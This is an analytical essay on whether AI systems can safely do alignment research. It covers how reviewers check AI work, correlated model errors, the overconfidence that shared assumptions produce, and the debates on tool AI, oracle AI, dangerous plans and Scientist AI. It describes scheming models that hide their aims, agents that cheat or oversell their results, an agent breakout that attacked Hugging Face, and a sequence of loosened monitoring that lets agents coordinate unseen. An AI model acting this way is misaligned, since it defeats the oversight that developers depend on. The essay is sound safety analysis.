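The rates in the table are illustrations, and nobody has measured them for alignment proposals. If an AI became a better researcher as well as a more persuasive one, its better proposals could also make up for weaker review. If half of its proposals were sound, 60% of the approved ones would be sound, even with the persuasive mistakes.

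If a second review also passed 20% of unsound proposals, and its errors were independent of the first's, the share of approved proposals that are sound would rise to 69%. It would rise much less if both reviewers tended to miss the same flaws. Developers also hope to strengthen reviewers with AI, for example by having AI systems debate in front of a judge. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped a weaker AI judge only if the judge was above a certain level of capability.

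### Where people can check well

The share of unsound work that people mistakenly accept probably depends heavily on the kind of research, and Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it.

The easiest kind to evaluate is what he calls "number-go-up" work, in which researchers try to improve a clear numerical measure. Much of the work on making AI more capable is like this, such as improving how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Some alignment research is too, such as reducing how often a model flatters its users. The agents in the August 2026 experiment succeeded at this kind of work. People can easily see that a number has improved, though they still have to decide whether it measures what they care about.

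In what Carlsmith calls "normal science", people ask less precise questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or whether a hypothesis fits the data. He thinks people have a good record of answering them in fields like physics and biology because they can test ideas repeatedly against new evidence and often check the mathematics. Progress is harder in fields where those methods are less available, such as economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments.

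Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this category. One of his examples is the discovery that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned much more broadly. If an AI reported such a result, people could repeat the training, try other kinds of code and see whether the effect persisted. They can also examine a model's internal workings directly and run experiments at the speed of a computer, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. But scientists have rarely had to evaluate work by colleagues who were trying to sabotage their field, so their good record of evaluating research may not carry over to work by a scheming AI.

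Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate. Carlsmith uses the term for work that people can check only by thinking and arguing about it, because neither experiments nor formal methods help much when they need an answer. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are typical examples. In alignment, it includes developing overall strategies, identifying threats that nobody can yet test for, and building safety cases. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

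People have a much weaker record here, including in alignment itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers, disagreed for years about how AI would develop and how hard it would be to align. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people still can't work out which of them is right, even though both are honest and human. Yudkowsky doubts that those people could verify the arguments of AI systems that might be lying. Carlsmith is less pessimistic. He notes that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers, which gives developers a target for training an AI. But an argument can be good by philosophers' standards and still be wrong, and a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the argument for its safety is correct.

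Conceptual questions can also become testable. Researchers once discussed deception by AI almost entirely in theory, but they can now run experiments on it. Until a question becomes testable, people have to rely on the weakest kind of checking, sometimes for the decisions with the most at stake. A mistake in ordinary AI development may waste a training run, but the team can try again. Carlsmith warns that there might be no second attempt after a flaw in a safety case.

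### What to ask an AI for

People can therefore safely ask AI systems for more where they would notice a wrong answer before it did harm. A company could let agents propose hundreds of training methods, even if only a third of those its reviewers approved were good, as long as it could test each one cheaply and reliably. The same success rate would be unacceptable for safety assessments, because the company releases the model based on the assessment.

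How people phrase a request also affects how well they can check the answer. If a team asks whether its safety case is sound and the AI says yes, the team has learned little unless it already has good reason to trust the AI. If the team instead asks for the weakest step, it gets a specific objection that it can investigate. The AI may leave out the worst flaw, so a list of minor objections doesn't prove safety, but each correct objection helps the team improve the case.

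On conceptual questions, an AI can still suggest hypotheses, find counterexamples and work out what would follow if an assumption were false. People could then look for a prediction to test or a step to prove, which would turn part of the question into normal science. The rest is a matter of judgement, and if nobody on the team can explain why the AI's conclusion is better than the alternatives, the team defers to the AI by adopting it. How much a team can judge for itself will differ between teams and change over time. A researcher who has worked on a problem can safely use advice that a manager who has only read the summary could not, but she may lose that ability if the AI's methods develop faster than she can learn them.

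## How sound-looking results can produce a wrong safety assessment

A company could check every paper its AI systems write, find no mistakes, and still be badly wrong about whether its next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could fail this way even if the AI doing the research is not scheming. They are concerned that people and AI systems could fail to find a way to align the next model while the company believes they have succeeded, which would be worse than a failure the company knows about.

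Others also worry more about bad work than about sabotage. According to *Anti-Slop Interventions*, Wentworth thinks disaster would typically come from "slop", AI work that looks good but is wrong. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, suggests that honest mistakes may be the more serious danger because they are harder to see. People notice when an AI cheats on easy tasks, so they can try to correct it. If an AI tried hard to solve difficult alignment problems but wasn't good enough, its solutions might look right both to people and to the AI.

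### A chain of assessments

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, a company develops a series of increasingly capable agents. Agent 0 helps human researchers align Agent 1, Agent 1 then helps align Agent 2, and so on. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment of the next agent, which could be a formal safety case, a risk report or just one expert's judgement. If the assessment is favourable enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

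The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a company estimated a 2% chance of scheming for each of a hundred models, about two of them should turn out to be schemers. Even a calibrated 2% risk adds up over a long chain of agents. If each of ten agents independently had a 2% chance of scheming, the chance that at least one was scheming would be about 18% (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>).

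The plan works only if Agent 0 is not scheming. It also relies on steps small enough for each agent to be able to align the next. A mistake at one step can damage the next, because a scheming agent that passed its assessment would help assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues therefore say that each assessment should also estimate whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research.

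### Why someone has to judge what the tests mean

In a 2024 essay, Leike distinguished crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as working out what a research paper implies. Bowkis and colleagues add that some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though they would struggle to write down a rule for recognizing one, so they can train an AI on their answers. On tasks that are hard to supervise, training an AI on people's answers would teach it people's mistakes.

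Alignment research has several tasks of this kind because nobody can measure alignment directly. A company cannot put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as tests of honesty, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models that they have deliberately made misaligned. Someone then has to decide how strong the evidence from a good proxy result is for the real model, and how to combine many such results into one estimate. Someone also has to choose which lines of research to pursue and notice what those lines leave out.

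At first, people would make most of these judgements. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks that look clear-cut also involve many small judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour decides which behaviours to look for, what situations to build and how to interpret an ambiguous response. Later, agents would invent the measures and write the assessments, while people would act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

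### Why AI errors may be harder to find

Human researchers also misjudge hard questions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers would have more trouble finding an AI's mistakes.

Training AI systems for human approval can leave faults that reviewers tend to miss. For example, if reviewers reliably mark down a report with no control group but overlook a test that is too easy, training will remove the first fault and leave the second. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks. Reviewers are also least likely to notice on those tasks.

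AI systems can also make mistakes that a person would not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well as a result. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to check it. This mistake is easy to correct once someone points it out, but other clues that the model is being tested would be harder to find, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle features of the writing.

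The amount of research is also a problem. A person who spends one working day on each paper would need about four years to read 1,000 of them, and a company in a hurry would probably allow much less time. The reviewer also has to consider how the papers depend on one another, and the number of pairs rises from 45 for ten papers to 499,500 for 1,000. Even checking every pair would not be enough, because a group of results can be dependent when no two of them are. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the three results are independent, but any two determine the third.

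Human reviewers may be unable to evaluate some arguments. An AI might conclude that a model is safe from a pattern it has learned across a vast number of training runs, or by using concepts that people do not have. The reviewers could check the data and the arithmetic, but they could not tell whether the conclusion followed.

Finally, AI systems doing research may all make the same mistake, because a thousand agents running on the same model share its training and blind spots. Human reviewers and researchers who use the same methods also share biases, but copies of one model are an extreme case.

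### How often AI systems make the same mistake

There is good evidence that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but without an answer key nobody could tell which model was right.

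Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of AI judges adds. Nine models from seven families answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The measure comes from survey statistics:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

On the main set of questions, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

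Kohli estimates that panels of ten people supply between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of question. The comparison probably favours the people, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, so a misconception that most people share would count as the truth. The questions were also all short and had fixed answers, so they are a poor substitute for a research programme.

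Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts false claims at the same rate *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

rate of shared error = *p*<sup>2</sup> + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of them. In one set of measurements, Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity and found error correlations of 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. With each model accepting 10% of false claims, those correlations would give shared error rates of 4.2% and 3.3%. The measured rates were 9.8% and 8.9%, and with another way of reading the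 activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. A more accurate second model would usually help more than an unrelated one, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues consider an agent that writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of AI behaviour, which explains what a model does by the character it has learned to play. Even if each paper reports its uncertainty accurately, anyone who treats the ten as independent will be far too confident that the successor is not scheming, because if the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten is unreliable.

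Suppose, for illustration, that people have no idea whether the new model is scheming, so they start with even odds. If each of ten independent papers doubles the odds that the model is safe, the odds of safety become 2<sup>10</sup> to 1, or 1,024 to 1. The probability of scheming is then 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is false the papers are worthless. In that case people are back where they started, with a 50% chance of scheming. The overall probability is

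(0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 0.1%) ≈ 10%

The risk is about a hundred times higher than it seemed, even though every paper is correct given its own assumption. More papers of the same kind would barely reduce the risk.

| Papers | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | With a 20% chance of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 37% |
| 3 | 11% | 19% |
| 5 | 3% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
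| 20 | 0.0001% | 10% |

Ten more papers would leave the answer at 10%, but reducing the chance of a false assumption from 20% to 2% would bring the answer down to about 1%.

For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the papers have nothing in common except the theory, and that they are useless if the theory is false, though they might also be misleading. It also assumes that whether the theory is true has no bearing on whether the model is scheming, and that the 20% is people's estimate after seeing the results.

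The last of these matters more than it may seem. Suppose that, before anyone ran an experiment, the estimated chance that the theory was false was 20%. If the theory is true, each experiment comes out well for 80% of safe models and 40% of scheming ones, so a good result doubles the odds of safety. If the theory is false, every experiment comes out well, whether or not the model is scheming. Ten good results in a row should then cast doubt on the theory, because they are much more likely if the tests cannot fail. After those results, the probability that the theory is false rises to 82%, and the probability of scheming is 41%.

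The general point is older than the debate about AI research. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), on the risks of particle physics experiments, argues that anyone who relies on a very low estimate of a catastrophe's probability must also consider the chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. It cites research that found flawed statistics in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and suggests that the chance that the collider's safety assessment was wrong was between one in a hundred and one in ten.

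A flawed assessment removes a reason for thinking the risk is tiny, but it does not make a disaster likely. People are left with whatever they had good reason to believe before, which in the example was a 50% chance of scheming. Someone who started at 1% would end up at about 0.2%, so much of the disagreement about such assessments may come from people's different starting estimates.

Real assessments are harder to correct than this one because the assessor has no list of shared assumptions. An assessor can easily see that two papers use the same method, but may miss that they depend on the same unstated belief about how models learn. The connections can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new agent that learns to manipulate its own training. Papers on many subjects may have assumed that it couldn't, and they would all become unreliable at once. Banks made a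 comparable mistake before 2008, when they priced bundles of mortgages using data from years of rising house prices. Prices then fell across the United States, and loans that had seemed unrelated defaulted at the same time.

### Why trial and error may come too late

Other sciences also go wrong for long periods and recover. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think science has progressed largely because later work exposes earlier mistakes, and less because individual scientists judge hard questions well.

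The mistake about the aether did no harm while it went unnoticed, but if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the company may find out only after it has deployed a misaligned AI. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Developers who want an AI to make money can let it trade with imaginary money, then real money, and eventually have it try to raise the value of a whole company. The later tests are more informative, and failing them costs more, but the developers can survive a failure and learn from it. The most direct test of a superintelligent AI's alignment is to release it and see what happens, and developers may not get the chance to learn from a failure of that test.

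A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes a similar comparison. Capabilities research eventually affects things people can count, such as revenue, so the commenter concludes that it might be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment.

How serious this is depends on whether dangerous failures appear first in a milder form. A reader of Griffin's note replied that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between one model and the next. If that continues, companies will learn a good deal from each model's faults before they build its successor. OpenAI could learn from the Hugging Face incident in this way, by studying what its agents had done and changing how it trained and contained them. But trial and error in small steps is much less useful against scheming than against faults that models show openly, because a scheming AI has a reason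 to behave well until it can succeed. Its predecessors' record might therefore contain no warning.

### How far the argument holds

Much of the argument applies to human research too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. Physicists working independently in different countries shared a false belief in the aether for decades. Ten human papers that depended on one theory would produce the same 10% in the calculation above. The argument therefore supports caution about any safety assessment that combines a large body of uncertain research, whoever did it. The claim specific to AI is that its errors will be harder to find. The studies of correlated errors support part of that claim, but the rest is mostly reasoning about how AI systems are likely to develop.

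Present-day errors are often easy to catch. Models frequently write in their reasoning that they are about to cheat, and when they misreport their work, checking the files may be enough to reveal it. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to change as agents take on harder tasks. There is little direct evidence about how well alignment researchers would catch errors. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers AI work with planted flaws, without telling them, and count how many they find. Its author now thinks the experiment mostly would not work as designed, though a similar one might.

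One reader of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues objected that it exaggerates the danger of false confidence. People who know that some AI research is bad will trust all of it less, even if they can't tell which parts are bad. They might give a million AI-written papers only as much weight as a few thousand human ones. The company would then waste a great deal of research, but it wouldn't be misled.

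Careful readers probably would discount the results, but this protects them only if they discount the whole body of work for what its parts have in common. Suppose they instead discount each paper separately, deciding that it raises the odds of safety by only a fifth rather than doubling them. Ten papers would then leave a 14% chance of scheming, which seems suitably cautious. A hundred papers would leave about one chance in 80 million, because even small increases compound. A company that wants to release a product also has a motive to discount too little.

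The argument mostly does not apply to crisp tasks. Clark reports that a startup's AI system found a complete proof of a conjecture on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it, so readers did not have to trust the system or follow its reasoning. Some alignment work is nearly as easy to score. Chen and colleagues, for example, measured ten failures with public benchmarks. But Lean can confirm only that a theorem follows from its premises. It is a fuzzy question whether a theorem about an idealised AI applies to a real one, or whether a benchmark for deception measures the kind of deception that matters. Such questions will make up a larger share of people's work as agents do more of the crisp work.

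### Which kinds of advice are at risk

The argument is about a plan in which AI systems gradually take over the research, but it also applies to some uses that people would call advice. The most obvious is asking an AI how likely a model is to be safe. Another is asking which results in a large literature matter most. A team might do this to avoid combining hundreds of papers itself, but as Bowkis and colleagues observe, it would then have to trust the AI's choice of what to read. Advice about which research to fund can leave a whole kind of failure unstudied, and the resulting papers would not reveal the gap. If an AI designs a measure of alignment, a flaw in the measure affects all later research that uses it.

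Advice is safer when a mistake affects only one answer and people can find it. This is usually true of code that a researcher tests and of an objection to one step of an argument.

Even this safer kind of advice can mislead people when they combine it. Suppose a team asks an AI ten narrow questions, checks each answer competently and writes the safety assessment itself. If all ten answers depend on the same mistaken theory, the team will be overconfident, even though no AI judged whether the model was safe. Checking the answers one at a time would not reveal the problem. The team would have to ask what single mistake could make all ten answers worthless and find out how likely that mistake is.

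## Whether a plan is safer when the AI only writes it

Bounded advice is appealing largely because an AI that can only write seems unable to do much harm. If it recommends a dangerous experiment, a person still has to run the experiment and can refuse. Some researchers think this reasoning fails for the most ambitious uses of AI, because a plan can be dangerous no matter who carries it out.

### Tools and oracles

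In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that people worried about AI risk usually assumed that a very capable AI would act on its own. He proposed **tool AI** and gave the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only displays them, so he still does the driving. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, and the user decides what to do.

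Yudkowsky replied the same year that showing the user a plan is harder than it looks. A driver cares about only a few effects of a route, such as how long it takes, so programmers know in advance what to display. A plan for curing a disease or retraining an AI has countless effects, and to choose which ones to mention, the tool needs to know what people would object to. Giving an AI that knowledge is a large part of the alignment problem. Eli, a commenter on Yudkowsky's reply, sketched a planning AI with a separate model of human beings to help with this. Eli said developers would first need a way to tell how good that model was, and a way to stop the planner from favouring plans that scored well only because they exploited gaps in the model.

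Also in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined **oracle AI**, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They considered ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One reason is that an answer can change what people do. An oracle that talks with its users for months has many chances to persuade them. If it can reply only "yes" or "no", it has far fewer chances, but it can't explain its reasoning.

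An AI asked for a difficult research plan might first have to choose what to read, set itself smaller problems and run experiments. More computing power would help with all of these, and an AI that can run code might try to get it without permission. OpenAI's agents were working in a testing environment when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face. A company that asks an AI only for a document therefore still has to control what the AI does while writing it.

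### The argument from dangerous plans

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether restricting an AI's output to a plan would make it safe enough. Ngo imagined a system that makes much better plans than any person but "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked where the extra safety was supposed to come from. He gave the example of an AI that designs microscopic machines, and saw no obvious difference between the AI sending the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself and its users reading the sequences and retyping them into an email.

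The argument behind this reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A plan that achieves a very hard goal comes from a powerful search through possible actions and their consequences.
2. Most plans that would achieve such a goal also have effects that nobody wants.
3. The people who read the plan can't reliably recognise those effects.
4. So the plan is still dangerous if people carry it out themselves.

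Yudkowsky used "search" to mean any process that finds actions leading to a particular result, whether or not it resembles a mind. He gave the example of a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever output will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no feelings or intentions, but if its operators' deaths would lead to more paperclips, it emits something that kills them. His example of a perfectly safe planner was a one-line program that prints an instruction to Ngo to go and save the world. It is safe because it leaves all the difficult thinking to Ngo. Yudkowsky thought the danger grows with the amount of work that goes into finding the plan.

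Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with Wentworth, gives a fuller version of the claim about unwanted effects. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by likelihood of success. Most plans near the top involve acquiring a lot of resources, since resources help with almost anything, and most ways of acquiring them conflict with what people value. Wentworth thinks that acceptable plans are a tiny share of those that would work, so the hard part is finding one at all. People tend to imagine instead that if they asked an oracle for 100 plans, about half would be reasonable.

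The same thing could happen with a small request about alignment. Suppose a company asks an AI for the fastest way to get a model's score on a scheming test below 1%. Finding and removing the cause might take a year. Training the model directly against the test might take two months and would risk teaching it to hide its scheming. Rewriting the test so that the model can easily tell it is being tested might take a week. If the AI ranked the plans by speed, it would recommend rewriting the test, even if it had no hidden goal and no access to the model. A competent researcher would reject this plan immediately, but the argument concerns plans whose faults are much harder to see.

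Yudkowsky later argued that if any AI output is decisive for humanity's survival, people can't check it before they use it. In his view, such an output would have to exploit facts about the world that people don't know, so they couldn't work out all its results. If they could, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field. He compared them to someone in the thirteenth century who could study every part of an air conditioner's design and still not understand why cold air comes out, because they don't know the physics it relies on.

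Ngo described a system that plans only for hypothetical situations, and so has no aim in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, but he doubted that ordinary training would reliably produce such a system. He also pointed out that anyone could describe the real world to it as another hypothetical. The planner would then be "one line of outer shell command away" from a system that carries out its plans.

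Two months later, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, went over the debate with Yudkowsky and summarised him as thinking that unexecuted plans "might be an improvement, but not a big one". Yudkowsky rejected even this. He saw no significant improvement if the plans were supposed to be powerful enough for humans to save the world with them, and he thought an AI that produced weaker plans would be practically useless.

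Yudkowsky sets such a high standard of usefulness because he thinks the first developers of a very capable AI will have, at best, between three months and two years before others can build one that destroys the world. In his view, they must use that time to do something drastic enough to prevent this. Ngo suggested that making rapid progress on alignment could be enough. Yudkowsky thought this was an especially dangerous choice, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He would rather have an AI design microscopic machines.

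This assumption matters a great deal for bounded advice. Yudkowsky's argument, if it is right, shows that an AI weak enough for its advice to be safe can't give people the decisive help he thinks they need. It does not show that a list of flaws in an experiment is dangerous. Someone who expects progress to come from many modest improvements, or who thinks developers could agree to slow down, can accept much of the argument and still see a lot of value in advice.

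### Hard problems that narrow systems have solved

The claim that hard goals require a dangerous kind of search has turned out wrong for some goals. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* begins with the observation that AI has met several grand challenges with far less general systems than people expected. The standard example is chess, where a program searches through the consequences of its moves better than any grandmaster, but its search covers only the board.

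In a reply to Raemon, Ngo tested the argument about curing cancer by replacing the goal with others, such as beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, solving alignment, and taking over the galaxy. The argument is plainly wrong about chess, and Ngo guessed that it was also wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant that it was right about taking over the galaxy. Anyone who applies it to alignment research therefore has to explain why solving alignment is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

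Yudkowsky had already agreed that mathematics might be an exception. He told Ngo that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would drop everything else to work on that. But he thought science was more dangerous than mathematics. A computer can check a proof, while people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world. Designing an experiment is a kind of planning too, because the scientist looks for a set-up whose results will distinguish between hypotheses.

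Ngo replied that these things come in degrees, and they found an intermediate case, in which an AI analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. Yudkowsky accepted that this would be more dangerous than mathematics and perhaps less dangerous than active science, but he couldn't think of a way to save the world with it.

Alignment research includes work at each of these levels. Proving a theorem about an idealised AI is mathematics. Reading the records of another model's behaviour is like analysing the collider data, because the AI has no influence on what it observes. Choosing and running the next experiment is active science, and so is most of what Chen and colleagues' agents did when they searched for ways to correct ten alignment failures. A company could use this ordering to decide where to allow an AI the most freedom, although it would lose some of the most useful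 work if it allowed nothing beyond reading records.

However, a narrow task does not guarantee a narrow system. Yudkowsky compared the problem to training an AI to drive red cars well without it also being able to drive blue ones, when the two skills are almost the same. He thinks research and outwitting people overlap about as much. Ngo thinks they overlap less than they seem to in humans. Evolution shaped people to compete for power and hardly at all to do science, so an AI trained on science might become much better than people at research while remaining worse at seeking power.

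Neither of them could say where the dangerous level begins. Ngo asked why it should not be at tasks half as hard, or ten times as hard, as the ones his critics had in mind. The systems that developers now use for research also don't fit either picture well. They are general models, not chess programs, but people still find them much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Their success so far is evidence that the dangerous level is not very low, but it is only weak evidence about how much further developers can go.

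### Small steps in place of a whole plan

People do not have to accept a plan all at once. Shah argued that having the AI only write the plan offers real protection, because the people carrying it out may notice that something is wrong. To cause a catastrophe, the plan would have to be so complicated that they didn't realise where it was leading. This would not protect people from an arbitrarily intelligent AI, but it would raise the level of intelligence at which the danger begins. Shah thought there was a reasonable chance that it would raise that level far enough for people to get the help they need before AI reaches it.

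A team can raise that level further by asking for one step at a time, trying it on a small scale, and looking at what happened before deciding whether to ask for another. Doctors can learn a lot about a drug without knowing how it works by giving it to a few patients before they give it to thousands. The thirteenth-century observer could likewise test the air conditioner by switching it on in an empty room. Yudkowsky's claim that people can't check a decisive output is about checking it before anyone has tried any part of it.

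But a trial reveals only the effects that appear while it runs. Suppose an AI advises a company to make its monitoring system less sensitive because it raises too many false alarms. A month later, the AI suggests letting research agents share their notes, which saves computing power. Then it suggests running the longest experiments overnight, when the machines are idle. Each change works as promised, and a different manager approves each one. Together, the changes allow a large group of agents to coordinate for hours while nobody is watching. To catch this, the company would have to put someone in charge of checking what the accepted changes allow in combination.

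Ngo suggested restricting the form of the plan instead. If an AI can give only a short, general description, it has little room to hide anything, and people fill in the details themselves. He hoped training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on influencing the people who carry out the solution. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in an AI capable of designing microscopic machines. He also asked why people hadn't already thought of the plan if a short description was enough for them to follow it.

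People often fail to think of a simple idea that they can easily use once they hear it, such as controlling for a variable that everyone had overlooked. Such advice can be valuable even to experts, though it probably becomes rarer as the problems get harder. A short recommendation can still be bad if the reasons for it are too long for anyone to follow.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed instead to build an AI with no goals, which they call **Scientist AI**. One part would generate theories to explain the data it has seen, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Its developers would train it to explain the world, not to imitate or please people. For example, if it were given a report that a new model is safe, it should treat the report as something to explain. The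 model may be safe, or the report's writer may have been careless.

Bengio and colleagues want to use such a system to speed up science, including research on AI safety, and also to supervise AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action is to cause harm:

block the action if P(harm | action, situation) > threshold

If the threshold were one in 10,000 and an action's estimated risk were one in 1,000, the system would block the action. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept.

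This answers the argument from dangerous plans more directly than a rule against acting does. Scientist AI is supposed to estimate what is true, rather than look for whatever will bring about a result, as a planner does. If it works as intended, it has no reason to hide a plan's side effects from the person who asks about them. A planner that scores its answers by what they lead people to do might have one.

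Users could still turn Scientist AI into a planner. Suppose a company asks it how likely each of a million possible training programmes is to produce a safe model, then adopts the one with the highest probability. The company has carried out a powerful search, even though the AI only answered questions. The highest estimate is also likely to be too high, as with the agents' best scores in the August 2026 experiment. Yudkowsky's remark about the extra line of code therefore applies to Scientist AI too, though the people who add the line would at least know they had added it and could ask about the chosen programme's side effects.

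It would also be hard to confirm that the system has no goals. Developers can choose what they train an AI to do, but they can't tell from its good answers what it learned. The 2025 proposal was a research programme, and its value for alignment depends on whether anyone can build a system that answers hard questions as well as an agent does and can be shown to have no goals.

### Smart enough to help, too weak to be dangerous

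If neither written output nor the absence of goals guarantees safety, developers might use an AI that is good enough to solve alignment but too weak to defeat the people supervising it. Sceptics doubt that such an AI can exist. An AI that understands minds well enough to align a superintelligent one would spend much of its time thinking about the motives of AI systems. It would probably notice any conflict between its own motives and its instructions, and would know a great deal about how to build a successor that served its own ends. Even if an AI could be capable enough without being too dangerous, companies competing to build better models may quickly move past that level of ability.

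Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in connection with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Chapter 11 discusses OpenAI's Superalignment programme and the wider idea of having AI do the alignment work. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, one of the book's accompanying online texts, describes the difference between a young field and a mature one as a central point of the chapter. They compare AI alignment to alchemy. Early submarines often crashed, flooded or exploded, and engineers learned from these accidents how to build safe ones, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people will be able to learn how to align a superintelligent AI this way.

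*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* bases its objection to delegation on the view that alignment is hard. It argues that serious attempts to solve alignment tend to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. An AI that could supply that understanding would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive". It also argues that people can't tell right solutions from wrong ones, and that the field already fails to do so when everyone involved is human, nobody is trying to deceive anyone and researchers have years to think.

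Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how a company might waste a warning. An early model that has not yet considered deception might openly say that a more capable version would betray its developers. The company could decide that the model had picked this up from alarming articles in its training data, and train it to stop saying so. Doing this repeatedly would in effect teach the company's models to deceive it. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a hypothetical, but it fits the experience of OpenAI and Apollo Research, who trained a model against scheming and could not be sure how much of the improvement was real.

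The weakest part of the case is that it treats solving alignment as a single feat. Human researchers make some progress on alignment, and none of them could overpower humanity. So some level of ability must be useful for the work but not enough for a takeover, although thousands of fast copies of an AI could do far more than one person with the same skills. As a small example, Chen and colleagues' agents found useful ways to correct known failures, and their cheating consisted mostly of resubmitting the same model.

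People who are more hopeful about delegation hope that such agents will help people build a somewhat stronger system that can be trusted with the next part of the research, not that they will align a superintelligent AI themselves. The stronger system would have to be honest about its work and do the research its developers intended, even where they couldn't check it, but it wouldn't have to share every human value. One of the main points in dispute is whether this is much easier than full alignment. The answer determines how far people could safely defer to AI systems near the human level.

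Whether an AI is too weak to do serious harm depends on the safeguards around it as well as its ability. An agent that could do serious harm with open internet access may be harmless on an isolated computer where people review its code. Better safeguards therefore let developers use more capable systems, for a while. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he expected less than five years to pass between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world if its developers gave it more computing power. If he is right, a capable but controllable AI can help only for a short time, so what people ask it to do first matters a great deal.

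### Which limit protects people

Each of these proposals limits something different, and a company can combine them.

| Limit | How it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On action: the AI only writes | People have time to object, and someone has to decide | People carry out a harmful plan that they don't understand |
| On capability: the AI is too weak to do great harm | Even a hostile AI has few options | The AI may be too weak to help, and developers will build stronger ones |
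| On scope: the AI answers a small question | People can check the answer or try it out cheaply | Many harmless answers can add up to a harmful plan |
| On selection: nobody rewards or picks answers for looking good | Mistakes are less likely to be the kind that reviewers miss | Nobody knows how to train a very capable planner this way |

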